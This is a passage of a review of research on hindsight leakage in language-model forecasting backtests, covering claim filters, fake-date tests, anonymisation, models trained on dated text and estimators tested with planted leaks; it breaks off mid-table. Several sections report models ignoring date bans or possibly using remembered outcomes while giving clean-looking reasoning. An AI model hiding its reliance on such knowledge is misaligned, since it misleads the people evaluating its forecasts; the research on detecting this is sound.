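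One of their own examples gives reason for doubt. TimeSPEC ranked Moderna, which later developed a COVID-19 vaccine, first among five healthcare companies. TimeSPEC cited the share price's strong recovery in 2019 and had a leakage rate of zero. The recovery was public knowledge by December 2019, but a model whose training data covers the vaccine may be more likely to select it over other available facts.

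The method can also make a forecast worse than it needs to be. On 23 June 2019, the basketball player Kevin Durant was a week away from agreeing to a contract worth about $41 million a year. The three simpler methods predicted almost exactly that, helped by later reports of the deal. TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million, an error that Zhang and colleagues call honest. But one of the claims they accept as legitimate is that the league's maximum salary for a player of Durant's experience was about $39.9 million. A forecaster who assumed that a star would get the maximum would have come much closer without using any later information.

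### Training a model to respect the date

TimeSPEC filters each answer and leaves the model unchanged. *TEMPO* describes a way to train the model itself to avoid later evidence. For each training question, the model writes several answers, each with a list of dated claims, some reasoning and a prediction. A checker counts the claims in each answer that date from after the as-of date. If any answer in the group contains one, the training scores the whole group on leakage alone. An answer with $n$ leaked claims then earns

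$$e^{-0.5n},$$

which is 1 for a clean answer, 0.61 for one leak and 0.37 for two. If every answer is clean, the score depends on how accurate the prediction is and how well the reasoning uses the evidence. The training then makes the better-scoring answers in each group more likely. Because accuracy counts only when the whole group is clean, the model can't make up for a leak by being right.

The method reduced leaked claims in all six combinations of two Qwen models and three tasks. The rates ranged from 2.1% to 12.7% with only an instruction, and from 0.6% to 3.7% with the method. Predictions improved in five of the six combinations. On basketball salaries, for example, one model's accuracy rose from 0.607 to 0.658, where 1 is perfect. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, this training keeps reducing leakage.

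However, both the proof and the measurements cover only claims that the model writes down. The training doesn't penalise a model for using an outcome it doesn't mention. Once a group of answers is clean, the training rewards correct predictions about events the model may remember. It could therefore teach the model to use its memory without saying so, as Li and colleagues suspect has happened with reasoning models, but the results don't show whether it does.

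*TEMPO*'s evidence that its trained models can predict is ambiguous. On share rankings from the first months of the pandemic, the trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630. Before this training, the same models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on rankings from after their cutoffs, about what guessing would give. *TEMPO* treats the difference as confirmation of predictive skill, but hidden memory explains it at least as well, because nobody in December 2019 could have known which companies would do well in a pandemic. The training questions on shares also began in July 2020, so the training rewarded the models for correct rankings from later in the pandemic. A better test would be to run the trained models on the rankings from after their cutoffs and see whether they still score higher.

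### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev's *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, looks for leakage by comparing forecasts rather than checking explanations. Its first test uses two prompts. One gives today's date as, say, 15 May 2005, supplies the latest American interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It also forbids the model to use any other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The other prompt has the same figures and ban but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that obeys the ban has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be similar.

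Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth, running each prompt 100 times for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. They compared the two sets of forecasts by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and calculating how often random shuffling would produce a gap as large. All three models failed this test on all three variables, even after a correction for the number of dates.

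The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. When given the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as signs of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three variables. When given a date in 2030, they treated inflation as the greater danger.

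Kimi-K2 openly cited events from the years it had been told to ignore. DeepSeek often cited none, and argued that because interest rates were already so low, a downturn was a greater risk than inflation. That argument is reasonable and would pass a check of its claims. But when only the date was changed, DeepSeek drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

This failure shows that the models didn't follow the three-year ban, but not that they used knowledge from after November 2008, since anyone making a forecast in that month already knew about the crisis. In the answers they read from this test, Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

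Eliseev and Seleznev's second test moves the ban to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest. A model given the real date can then legitimately use whatever it knows about that period. They still regard this as a source of bias, because a model forecasting today lacks similar background on the months since its training ended. All three models failed again, but because they had already failed the first test, the second can't separate this bias from leakage. The leak was explicit in at least one case, when Qwen3, forecasting inflation as of August 2008, cited the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

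Both tests assume that the date alone doesn't affect the forecasts. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the ban at August 2025, close to the models' release, and tried a series of future dates up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but large differences remained when the real and fake dates fell in the same month. A model could also pass both tests while still using later knowledge, if that knowledge affected both sets of forecasts equally.

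For a model that did pass the first test, Eliseev and Seleznev suggested scoring the forecasts made with real figures and a fake date, with the ban set at the real forecast date, which might avoid both hindsight and the extra background. They left the idea for later work, partly because they had no model that passed.

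## Disguising the text or training on older text

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't erase its memory of them. As a stronger remedy, testers can hide what a text is about so that the model can't connect it with anything it remembers, or use a model trained only on old text.

### Hiding the subject

The simplest way to disguise a text is to remove identifying names. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, deleted company names from news headlines before asking a GPT model how good the news was. They noticed that this wasn't always enough, because related details can identify a company just as well. For example, a headline about the iPhone points to Apple even with the company's name removed.

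Entity neutering, a procedure devised by Engelberg and colleagues, therefore tests the disguise and repeats it if necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, applied it to transcripts of companies' earnings calls:

1. A language model replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders.
2. A separate model tries to guess the company and the date. It succeeds if the name is a close match or the date is within seven days.
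3. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable wording, and the guesser tries again.
4. If the guesser succeeds again, the procedure starts over with stricter masking, for at most three rounds.

For example, "SEC" became "the regulatory body" in a call by Apple. After the third round, the procedure keeps the last version, even if the guesser can still identify it.

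The repetition makes the companies much harder to identify. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 66.9% of transcripts after a standard tool had replaced names, dates and numbers in a single pass, but in only 9.0% after the full procedure.

But GPT-4o-mini also did the masking, and a stronger model may recognise more. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models can often reconstruct names and dates from the surrounding text. Testers should at least use the model they are evaluating as the guesser. Even then, a wrong guess doesn't prove that memory has no effect. GPT-5 denied knowing many financial figures that it could pick from a list. A model might similarly link a description to a bad outcome even if it can't name the company.

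### What the disguise removes

Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer this suggests deepening trouble, while at a profitable technology company it may suggest good cost control. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model can no longer tell them apart, although an analyst at the time would have known which company it was.

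To measure this loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 transcripts and estimate the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within twelve months. The calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of October 2023, so the model is unlikely to have remembered the outcomes. The table shows how much the actual downgrade rate rose when the model's estimate rose by one standard deviation. A larger rise means a more informative estimate.

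| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrade rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| Masked in one pass, numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| Masked in one pass, people and organisations kept | 5.8 |
| Entity neutering | 4.9 |
| Masked in one pass, nothing kept | 4.7 |

When Wu and colleagues put the original and disguised estimates into the same regression, the disguised estimates added no detectable predictive power. The researchers also asked the model to quote the passage behind each judgement. Roughly three-fifths of the lost predictive power came from cases where the model quoted the same passage in both versions but judged the risk differently. Its judgements tended to be more pessimistic without names and figures.

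They then looked for leakage in calls from the year before the cutoff. The original transcripts were no more predictive for those calls than for calls after the cutoff, even for downgrades within three months. On this task, disguising the text removed information but no measurable leakage. That probably doesn't hold for heavily covered events such as elections or wars.

Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between results from original and neutered text as an upper bound on leakage. Wu and colleagues object that the difference also includes the effect of lost information, though this alone would only make the bound looser. The bound fails if the neutered text still prompts the model to recall something, or if hiding the name improves the model's reading. Glasserman and Lin found evidence of such an improvement, since trading on anonymised headlines worked better than trading on the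 originals in the period covered by the model's training. They attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the news. Wu and colleagues, using a newer model, found the opposite on headlines from after the cutoff. A tester therefore can't assume in advance whether anonymising will raise or lower a score.

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text rather than with placeholders. This should change the overall meaning only slightly, but the model may have learned in training what happened to the company whose name was swapped in.

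The loss of information also makes poor results hard to interpret. *AI cannot pick stocks*, by klementoninvesting, describes a test in which a Tsinghua University team had ten models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026, with all identifying information removed. Five beat the market index. After the team subtracted the returns that came from general features of the portfolios, such as a tilt towards one type of share, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gain of 0.2% and the other nine had losses. The models may have had no skill at picking shares, or the disguise may have removed information they needed to show it.

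Most forecasting questions can't be usefully disguised. Nobody can sensibly estimate whether COUNTRY_1 will join ALLIANCE_1 by DATE_1, and an agent can't search for news about either. Anonymising suits tasks in which a model judges many similar documents that the tester supplies, such as earnings calls or headlines. Its great advantage in these tasks is that testers can use the same model they want to evaluate.

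### Models trained on dated text

Researchers call a model chronologically consistent, or point-in-time, if its training data contain nothing from after a chosen date. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues released an early series of such models with *Time Machine GPT* (2024). *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ChronoGPT series, whose first model was trained on text up to 1999. Each later model continues the training of the previous one on another year's text, so later models have also trained for longer.

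In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this difference by training twelve models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Training took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, which a university can afford.

They date each web page by when a crawler saved it. A page saved in 2015 may have been written much earlier, but it can't contain anything from 2016.

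A model trained only on older text can still pick up later knowledge from the examples that teach it to follow instructions, because people or current models usually write them. Yan and colleagues had a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write questions and answers from each year's documents. It could use only words from the source document and a fixed list of function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns, and a script rejected any pair that contained other words. Another current model chose the documents, so hindsight could still affect the selection, but the effect is probably small because that model was rating them for quality.

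*SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models for scientific text, addresses leakage through the tokenizer, the program that decides before training which strings of letters the model will treat as single units, based on how common they are. A tokenizer built from recent text might give "covid" its own unit, which would give a model meant to represent 2018 a clue that the word matters. The SciTBERT developers therefore build a separate tokenizer for each year. They also date every text by the latest time anyone could have produced it.

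### Later text in an old corpus

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used a single, much earlier cutoff, the end of 1930, because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

No web crawler was saving copies of documents in 1930, so Levine and colleagues had to rely on catalogue dates, and some later text got in. Some of it came from modern documents with the wrong date, and some from later editions of old works. In those editions, the catalogue date may be correct for the work even though the file includes an introduction or footnotes that an editor added decades later, for example in the 1960s.

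Levine and colleagues found that text-recognition software based on AI models sometimes inserts modern facts when it transcribes historical print. Older software makes more errors, enough that models trained on its output achieve only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.

The developers of talkie filtered its training corpus with a classifier that looks for short word sequences typical of later periods, but the classifier missed some later text. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

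The later training also introduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues took examples of instructions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After the graded training, the smaller version tended to answer in the style of internet lists. This shows that a modern grader can affect how a model writes, although the change in style is not a leaked fact.

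### Checking a cutoff from the outside

Developers usually test a dated model by measuring how well it predicts text from before and after its cutoff. One common measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token, based on those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Yan and colleagues ran their 2020 model on company headlines from 2013 to 2024. Its perplexity began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs.

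A rise in a model's prediction error on later text is good evidence that the model hasn't seen most of that text, but later text may also be harder to predict for other reasons. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, notes that the rise should be compared with that of a control model.

A small leak can easily escape this test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models using bits per byte, a related measure for which lower is again better:

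| Model | Cutoff | Text before cutoff | Text after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |
| talkie, before instruction training | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM, before instruction training | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

Talkie has one of the clearest breaks, even though its developers know that its training data mentions the United Nations. The average over a large body of text barely changes if a model has learned a few later facts, but a backtest may include questions about those facts. Direct questions about major later events, like the one that revealed talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt, are therefore a necessary second check, but they also have limits. The 2024 version of DatedGPT made up an answer when asked about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025. A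 model with a clean cutoff would be expected to do this, but small models also make up answers about things that were in their training data.

### Predicting share prices from headlines

The most thorough test of the dated models used a task from finance. Yan and colleagues gave several families of models 61,290 daily company headlines from 2014 to 2024 and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean condition, a model with a cutoff at the end of one year classified the next year's headlines. In the other condition, the family's 2024 version classified all the headlines. Yan and colleagues also compared the dated models with ordinary models of similar size.

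The first number in each cell of the table is the extra return on the next day, in hundredths of a percentage point, when the model's verdict was one standard deviation more favourable. The second is the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. This ratio measures return relative to its variability, and higher is better.

| Model | Cutoff before each headline's year | Training covers most or all of the period |
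|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3, 3.20 | 33.0, 3.65 |
| PIT-4B, a larger dated model | 29.6, 3.37 | 32.7, 3.52 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8, 0.59 | 0.0, 1.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | – | 35.3, 4.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | – | 29.5, 3.75 |
| Gemma-3-4B | – | 26.9, 3.91 |

The clean versions of DatedGPT and PIT-4B did nearly as well as ordinary models on the first measure and somewhat worse on the second. So headlines help predict the next day's returns, and most of the apparent skill on this task does not depend on hindsight. He and colleagues had also found that the bias was modest when models predicted returns from news.

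Yan and colleagues report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 hundredths of a point for DatedGPT. They get it by predicting returns from two things together: the clean verdict $s^f$, and the difference between the verdict of the 2024 version, $s^b$, and the clean one. Leaving out the terms for company and date, the prediction is

$$\beta_1 s^f + \beta_2(s^b - s^f) = (\beta_1-\beta_2)s^f + \beta_2 s^b.$$

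A positive $\beta_2$ means that the 2024 version's verdict helps predict returns beyond what the clean version's verdict already predicts. Hindsight would have this effect, but two equally clean models that misread different headlines would also predict returns better together than either would alone. A positive $\beta_2$ is therefore weak evidence of leakage by itself.

The plain difference between 28.3 and 33.0, about a sixth, is easier to interpret. Some of the difference may come from better language skills, since DatedGPT's average on standard tests rises from 39.4 for the 2013 version to 41.8 for the 2024 one. Yan and colleagues consider better data an unlikely explanation, because each version was trained from scratch on the same amount of text and PIT-4B's clean versions performed steadily after 2014.

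### Clean but small

Judging whether a headline is good news is fairly easy, but a forecasting agent has to plan searches, compare sources and turn conflicting evidence into a probability. The dated models are far from able to do this. On MMLU, a four-choice exam covering academic subjects, the DatedGPT models score between 23% and 26%, which is about what guessing would give.

Talkie is ten times as large and has the same difficulty. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did nearly as well as the twin on language understanding and numeracy but much worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. After seeing examples of Python code, talkie and smaller related models could write some correct programs, but only single lines or slight changes to the examples.

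Researchers are building larger dated models. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, who built PIT-4B, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026). In common-sense reasoning and comprehension, these models approach LLaMA-7B, from 2023, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model from 2025. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1930 model at that level would still be far less capable than the systems people now want to test.

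A dated model therefore can't substitute for a frontier model in a backtest, and testers can't use its leakage to estimate how much a larger model leaks. Larger models probably memorize more, as GPT-5 seemed to in the test by Qian and colleagues, so a bias of a sixth in a model with 1.3 billion parameters could be much greater in GPT-5.

A dated model can show that old text contained a usable signal. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) found that numerical summaries of news, produced by RoBERTa and Llama-2, predicted share returns, but both models had trained on text written after much of the test period. Predictions using a ChronoGPT model with a cutoff of December 1999 were weaker overall but still significant. Hindsight can't explain that result, because the cutoff came before any of the news in the test. It is unclear whether the predictions weakened because ChronoGPT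 lacked hindsight, was less capable, or both. For this reason, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing dated models with ordinary ones of similar size.

A model whose training data doesn't reveal the outcome can still find it by searching today's web, so Ye and colleagues describe retraining on older text and searching a frozen archive as complementary.

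## Estimating how much leakage inflates a score

Neither a small dated model nor a tool that looks for traces of a test item in a model's memory can show how much a frontier model gains from hindsight. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that on ordinary benchmarks, evidence that a model saw an item establishes a risk, but measuring the effect on the score requires knowing how the model would have done without seeing it. Zhang and Stadie look for substitutes for that missing comparison in backtests so they can estimate inflation, the amount by which leakage improves a system's score. They tested their methods on leaks they had planted.

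### What bridge data are worth

Zhang and Stadie quantify the value of bridge data, the text written between the as-of date and the training cutoff, by comparing two hypothetical perfect forecasters. One has read only what existed on the as-of date, and the other has also read the bridge data. Suppose the first gives a recession a 30% chance and the second, after reading about factory closures and emergency budgets, gives it 60%. If 60% is the right probability given all that text, the 30% forecast's expected Brier score is worse by $(0.3-0.6)^2 = 0.09$. For a perfect forecaster, then, the inflation is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. It is large when events between the two dates changed the outlook, and close to zero when little happened.

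Real models extract only part of this information. Bridge data can also shift their forecasts at random, but Zhang and Stadie prove that random shifts unrelated to the outcome can only worsen the average score. Testers usually compare a commercial model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without the bridge data.

### A check that clean models fail

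Evaluators usually suspect leakage when a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. But a model without leakage may also do worse as questions get later, because training data cover recent periods more densely and the model's knowledge goes stale after the cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie tried a version of the check on five flagship models: GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3. They used 1,646 yes-or-no questions from the ForecastBench archive, which had resolved between mid-2024 and mid-2026. For each model they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so that it should not have memorised any of the outcomes. They then split these questions into an older and a newer half. The score was the model's improvement on the crowd,

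$$(c-y)^2-(p-y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the crowd's probability before the outcome was known, $p$ is the model's and $y$ is the outcome. Higher is better. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and an auditor would have flagged them for leakage.

MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017. It has the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie limited the questions for all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They conclude that the gaps depend on the length of the period the questions cover, as expected if recency caused them.

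A change in the questions could also explain this result. If questions from 2025 suited language models better than those from 2026, a gap would appear over a long period but not a short one, even without leakage.

It would be more serious if some outcomes had leaked. Zhang and Stadie treat the disappearance of the gaps in the shared period as evidence that the stated cutoffs are right, but that period begins in March 2026, so a test on it could detect an understated cutoff only if the training data ran past that month. A model whose data ran two months beyond a 2025 cutoff could have a gap in its own period and none in the shared one. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months, longer than the 30 days used here. A short overrun seems unlikely to explain the gaps in all four models, which come from three developers, but it may have widened some of them.

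It is unclear how much more recent knowledge usually helps a model forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that models with more recent knowledge will do better on questions that depend on recent trends, even without looking anything up. *FOReCAst* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found no clear advantage on questions close to a model's cutoff. Both could be right if weaker models can't make much use of more recent knowledge.

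### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of scored questions can separate leakage from skill and recency. Let $m$ be the model's average Brier score on questions of a given difficulty and date. Let $m_0$ be the score it would have got from legitimate information alone, and $L$ the improvement from leakage. Lower scores are better, so

$$m = m_0 - L,$$

with $L \ge 0$ before the cutoff and $L = 0$ after it. The honest score $m_0$ may vary with the date in any way, which allows for recency. The inflation $B$ is the average of $m_0 - m$ over the questions from before the cutoff. The theorem says that the scores are consistent with every value of $B$ in the range

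$$0 \le B \le \text{average of } (1-m).$$

The proof constructs a possible honest score for each value. Choose any number $t$ from 0 to 1, and suppose that the honest score before the cutoff was

$$m_0 = m + t(1-m).$$

This lies between $m$ and 1, so it is a possible Brier score, and it implies leakage of $t(1-m)$, which is never negative. After the cutoff, let the honest score equal the observed one. Every choice of $t$ then fits the observed scores exactly. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the inflation takes every value in the range, and it can't exceed the upper limit because a Brier score can't be worse than 1.

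If a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, leakage could have inflated that score by anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is implausible, because without leakage the model would have to be certain and wrong on every question. A tester might reasonably assume that without leakage the model would do no worse than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25. The inflation would then be between 0 and 0.10, but the model could still be a good forecaster or one that does no better than the constant forecast. Testing it on more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not narrow this range.

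The theorem is about average scores, while the argument by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu is about what a model trained earlier would have answered. Both imply that the missing information has to come from outside the backtest.

The theorem also implies that similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from dated mathematics and physics papers. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on questions from after their cutoffs. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoffs, as expected. On an earlier set of mathematics papers, three models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points after their cutoffs.

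Rewriting a text as a question seems to make it harder for a model to use what it memorised. This matters for forecasting because language models now write many test questions from news articles. If memorisation doesn't help with these questions, the score may not be inflated, but the lack of a decline can't establish that.

### A half-remembered answer

The theorem makes almost no assumption about how a leak changes a forecast. To work out which questions leakage affects most, Zhang and Stadie add one: a leak moves the forecast some fraction $w$ of the way from the honest probability $h$ to the outcome $y$. The model then reports

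$$p = (1-w)h + wy.$$

With $w=0$ it reports its honest forecast, and with $w=1$ it reports the outcome. The remaining distance to the outcome is $(1-w)$ times the original distance. If the honest squared error was $b_0=(h-y)^2$, the new one is $(1-w)^2b_0$, and the inflation on that question is

$$b_0-(1-w)^2b_0=b_0\,w(2-w).$$

Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given a 30% chance to an event that happened, and a faint memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%. Its squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.1225, a reduction of 0.3675. Complete recall would have reduced the error by 0.49, so moving the forecast halfway gives 75% of the full benefit. Moving it 30% of the way gives 51%.

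Partial remedies therefore reduce inflation less than they seem to. If a filter or an instruction halves the influence of a perfectly remembered answer, three-quarters of the inflation remains.

The formula also shows why an average leakage rate can mislead. If the honest forecast had been 90% instead of 30%, even complete recall would have improved the score by only 0.01. Leakage inflates the score most when the outcome would have surprised an honest forecaster and the training text covered it well. A backtest with a few famous surprises could therefore be more inflated than one with many unsurprising outcomes that the model remembers just as well.

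The assumption excludes misleading leaks, such as an early report that turned out to be wrong. It also isn't enough for a tester to estimate the inflation, because the honest forecast and the pull are both unknown. Zhang and Stadie estimate the inflation with two methods that economists commonly apply to the effects of policies.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One method, regression discontinuity, tests for a sudden change in the score at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie assume that performance without leakage changes gradually over time, since a model shouldn't know much less about the first week of December than about the last week of November. Memorised outcomes, however, should stop at the cutoff. If the average score worsens abruptly there, the size of the change estimates the leakage on questions just before the cutoff.

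Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff requires the right cutoff date. If the test assumes a December cutoff but training continued until February, there are leaked questions on both sides of the assumed date. The gap in scores can also understate leakage even when the date is right. Developers may have collected little text about the final weeks before the cutoff, so the model may not have learned many of the latest outcomes. Some questions that resolve soon after the cutoff are also effectively settled before it, such as an election with decisive polls. The model can answer these well using legitimate information, which narrows the gap.

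A jump in scores at the cutoff doesn't directly measure inflation on questions from two years earlier. To estimate that, a tester has to fit a curve to the scores after the cutoff, which leakage doesn't inflate, and extend it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this with coding problems. For one version of GPT-4o, the implied correction ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points, depending on the curve and the period used to fit it, so they report only the jump.

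### Comparing with a clean model

The other method, difference-in-differences, uses a second model that can't have memorised the outcomes. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the second model scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same questions. The tested model's score worsened by 0.06 and the second model's by 0.03, so the estimated inflation is 0.03, and the adjusted score on the older questions is 0.17.

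The clean model can be better or worse than the tested model, because a constant difference between their scores cancels out. But the estimate assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount between the two periods. The tester can't check this directly, because the score the tested model would get on the older questions without leakage is unknown.

Choosing too weak a clean model makes leakage look larger than it is. Such a model may gain little from recency, so subtracting its change leaves some of the tested model's gain from recency in the estimate. Zhang and Stadie showed this with Qwen3.5-35B, for which the estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the clean model and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The small dated models that Yan and colleagues trained would raise the same concern. Conversely, a clean model that gains more from recency than the tested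 model can hide real leakage.

Comparisons with clean models are also useful outside forecasting. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured how much paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered each model's accuracy, then subtracted the drop for a clean version of the same model. The difference was about zero for models trained only on legitimate material and 18.7 percentage points for models trained on the test questions. Without the subtraction, the audit would have found widespread contamination on one benchmark where there was none.

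Two further tests can detect leakage but can't measure its effect on the score. In one, Zhang and Stadie had models answer several rewordings of each question and looked for forecasts that consistently leaned towards the outcome without reaching it. This test misses leakage when a model remembers the outcome perfectly, and its results on real data changed with the calibration method.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* tests whether forecasts predict better where the model shows more signs of recalling the outcome. For companies' investment spending, it found this link before the cutoff. It did not detect one after the cutoff, but the recall measure hardly varied in that period, so the test had little chance of finding a link. The forecasts still predicted spending after the cutoff, so they contained some real information.

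### Planted leaks

To check the estimators against known leakage, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on about 95 million more tokens each. Most of this was ordinary text, but it included news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed.

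They used 988 questions that the original model did not already answer correctly with high confidence, and randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. They measured inflation as the difference between the two copies' Brier scores. With no documents, it was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. It rose with every increase in the number of documents, from about 0.01 with one document to about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

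Separate, published controlled experiments on the Hubble models found a similar rise when the leaks were part of a model's original training. Sixteen copies of a benchmark item raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies raised it by about 40. Those tests used ordinary exam questions, so they don't measure the effect of recency.

The partial-recall formula predicted inflation fairly well. Zhang and Stadie estimated the pull from how far the forecasts moved, then predicted the inflation in five groups of questions, sorted by the clean copy's error. With 64 documents, inflation rose from 0.010 in the group with the smallest errors to 0.128 in the group with the largest. The formula overestimated inflation in that last group, where the model used much less of what it had read.

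Sorting by the clean copy's actual error favours this pattern, because inflation is that error minus the other copy's. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand:

| Crowd's uncertainty (64 documents) | Measured inflation | Predicted inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Middle third | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Highest third | 0.053 | 0.127 |

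Zhang and Stadie say this preserves their conclusion, but the measured inflation no longer rises with difficulty. The questions that looked hardest in advance may therefore not have the most inflated scores.

They then applied the jump test as an outside auditor would, without using their knowledge of the planted documents, and it found the leak at the right date. Within 90 days of the pretend cutoff, the copy that had learned the outcomes had a jump of 0.052, while the clean copy had a jump of 0.012, which was not significant. A date 120 days earlier, where there should have been no jump, gave −0.014.

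The 0.052 jump at the cutoff was more than twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question, so subtracting the jump from the model's apparent performance would have overcorrected. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which taught the model to lean towards "no" in general. Its probabilities of "yes" fell by about 9 percentage points, even on questions without planted documents. This did little harm before the cutoff, where few answers were "yes", but it made scores after the cutoff worse by 0.028. The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse ones after it.

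Recency can cause a false alarm for leakage, as it did in the flagship models, but it didn't in this experiment. The documents without outcomes improved the clean copy's forecasts on their topics by 0.036, but its scores before and after the pretend cutoff differed by only 0.001.

### Results for current models

Zhang and Stadie first confirmed that the jump test can find leakage in commercial models. They used coding problems from LiveCodeBench, which dates each problem by the contest it appeared in. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff of October 2023, relative to models with later cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff of April 2024. Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop for either model at the other dates they tried.

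They then tested four models on the ForecastBench questions, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. A positive jump suggests leakage. The last column gives the smallest effect the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump at the cutoff | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
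| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | 0.053 |

None of these jumps was significant. For five models, Zhang and Stadie also compared scores before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the clean model:

| Model | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
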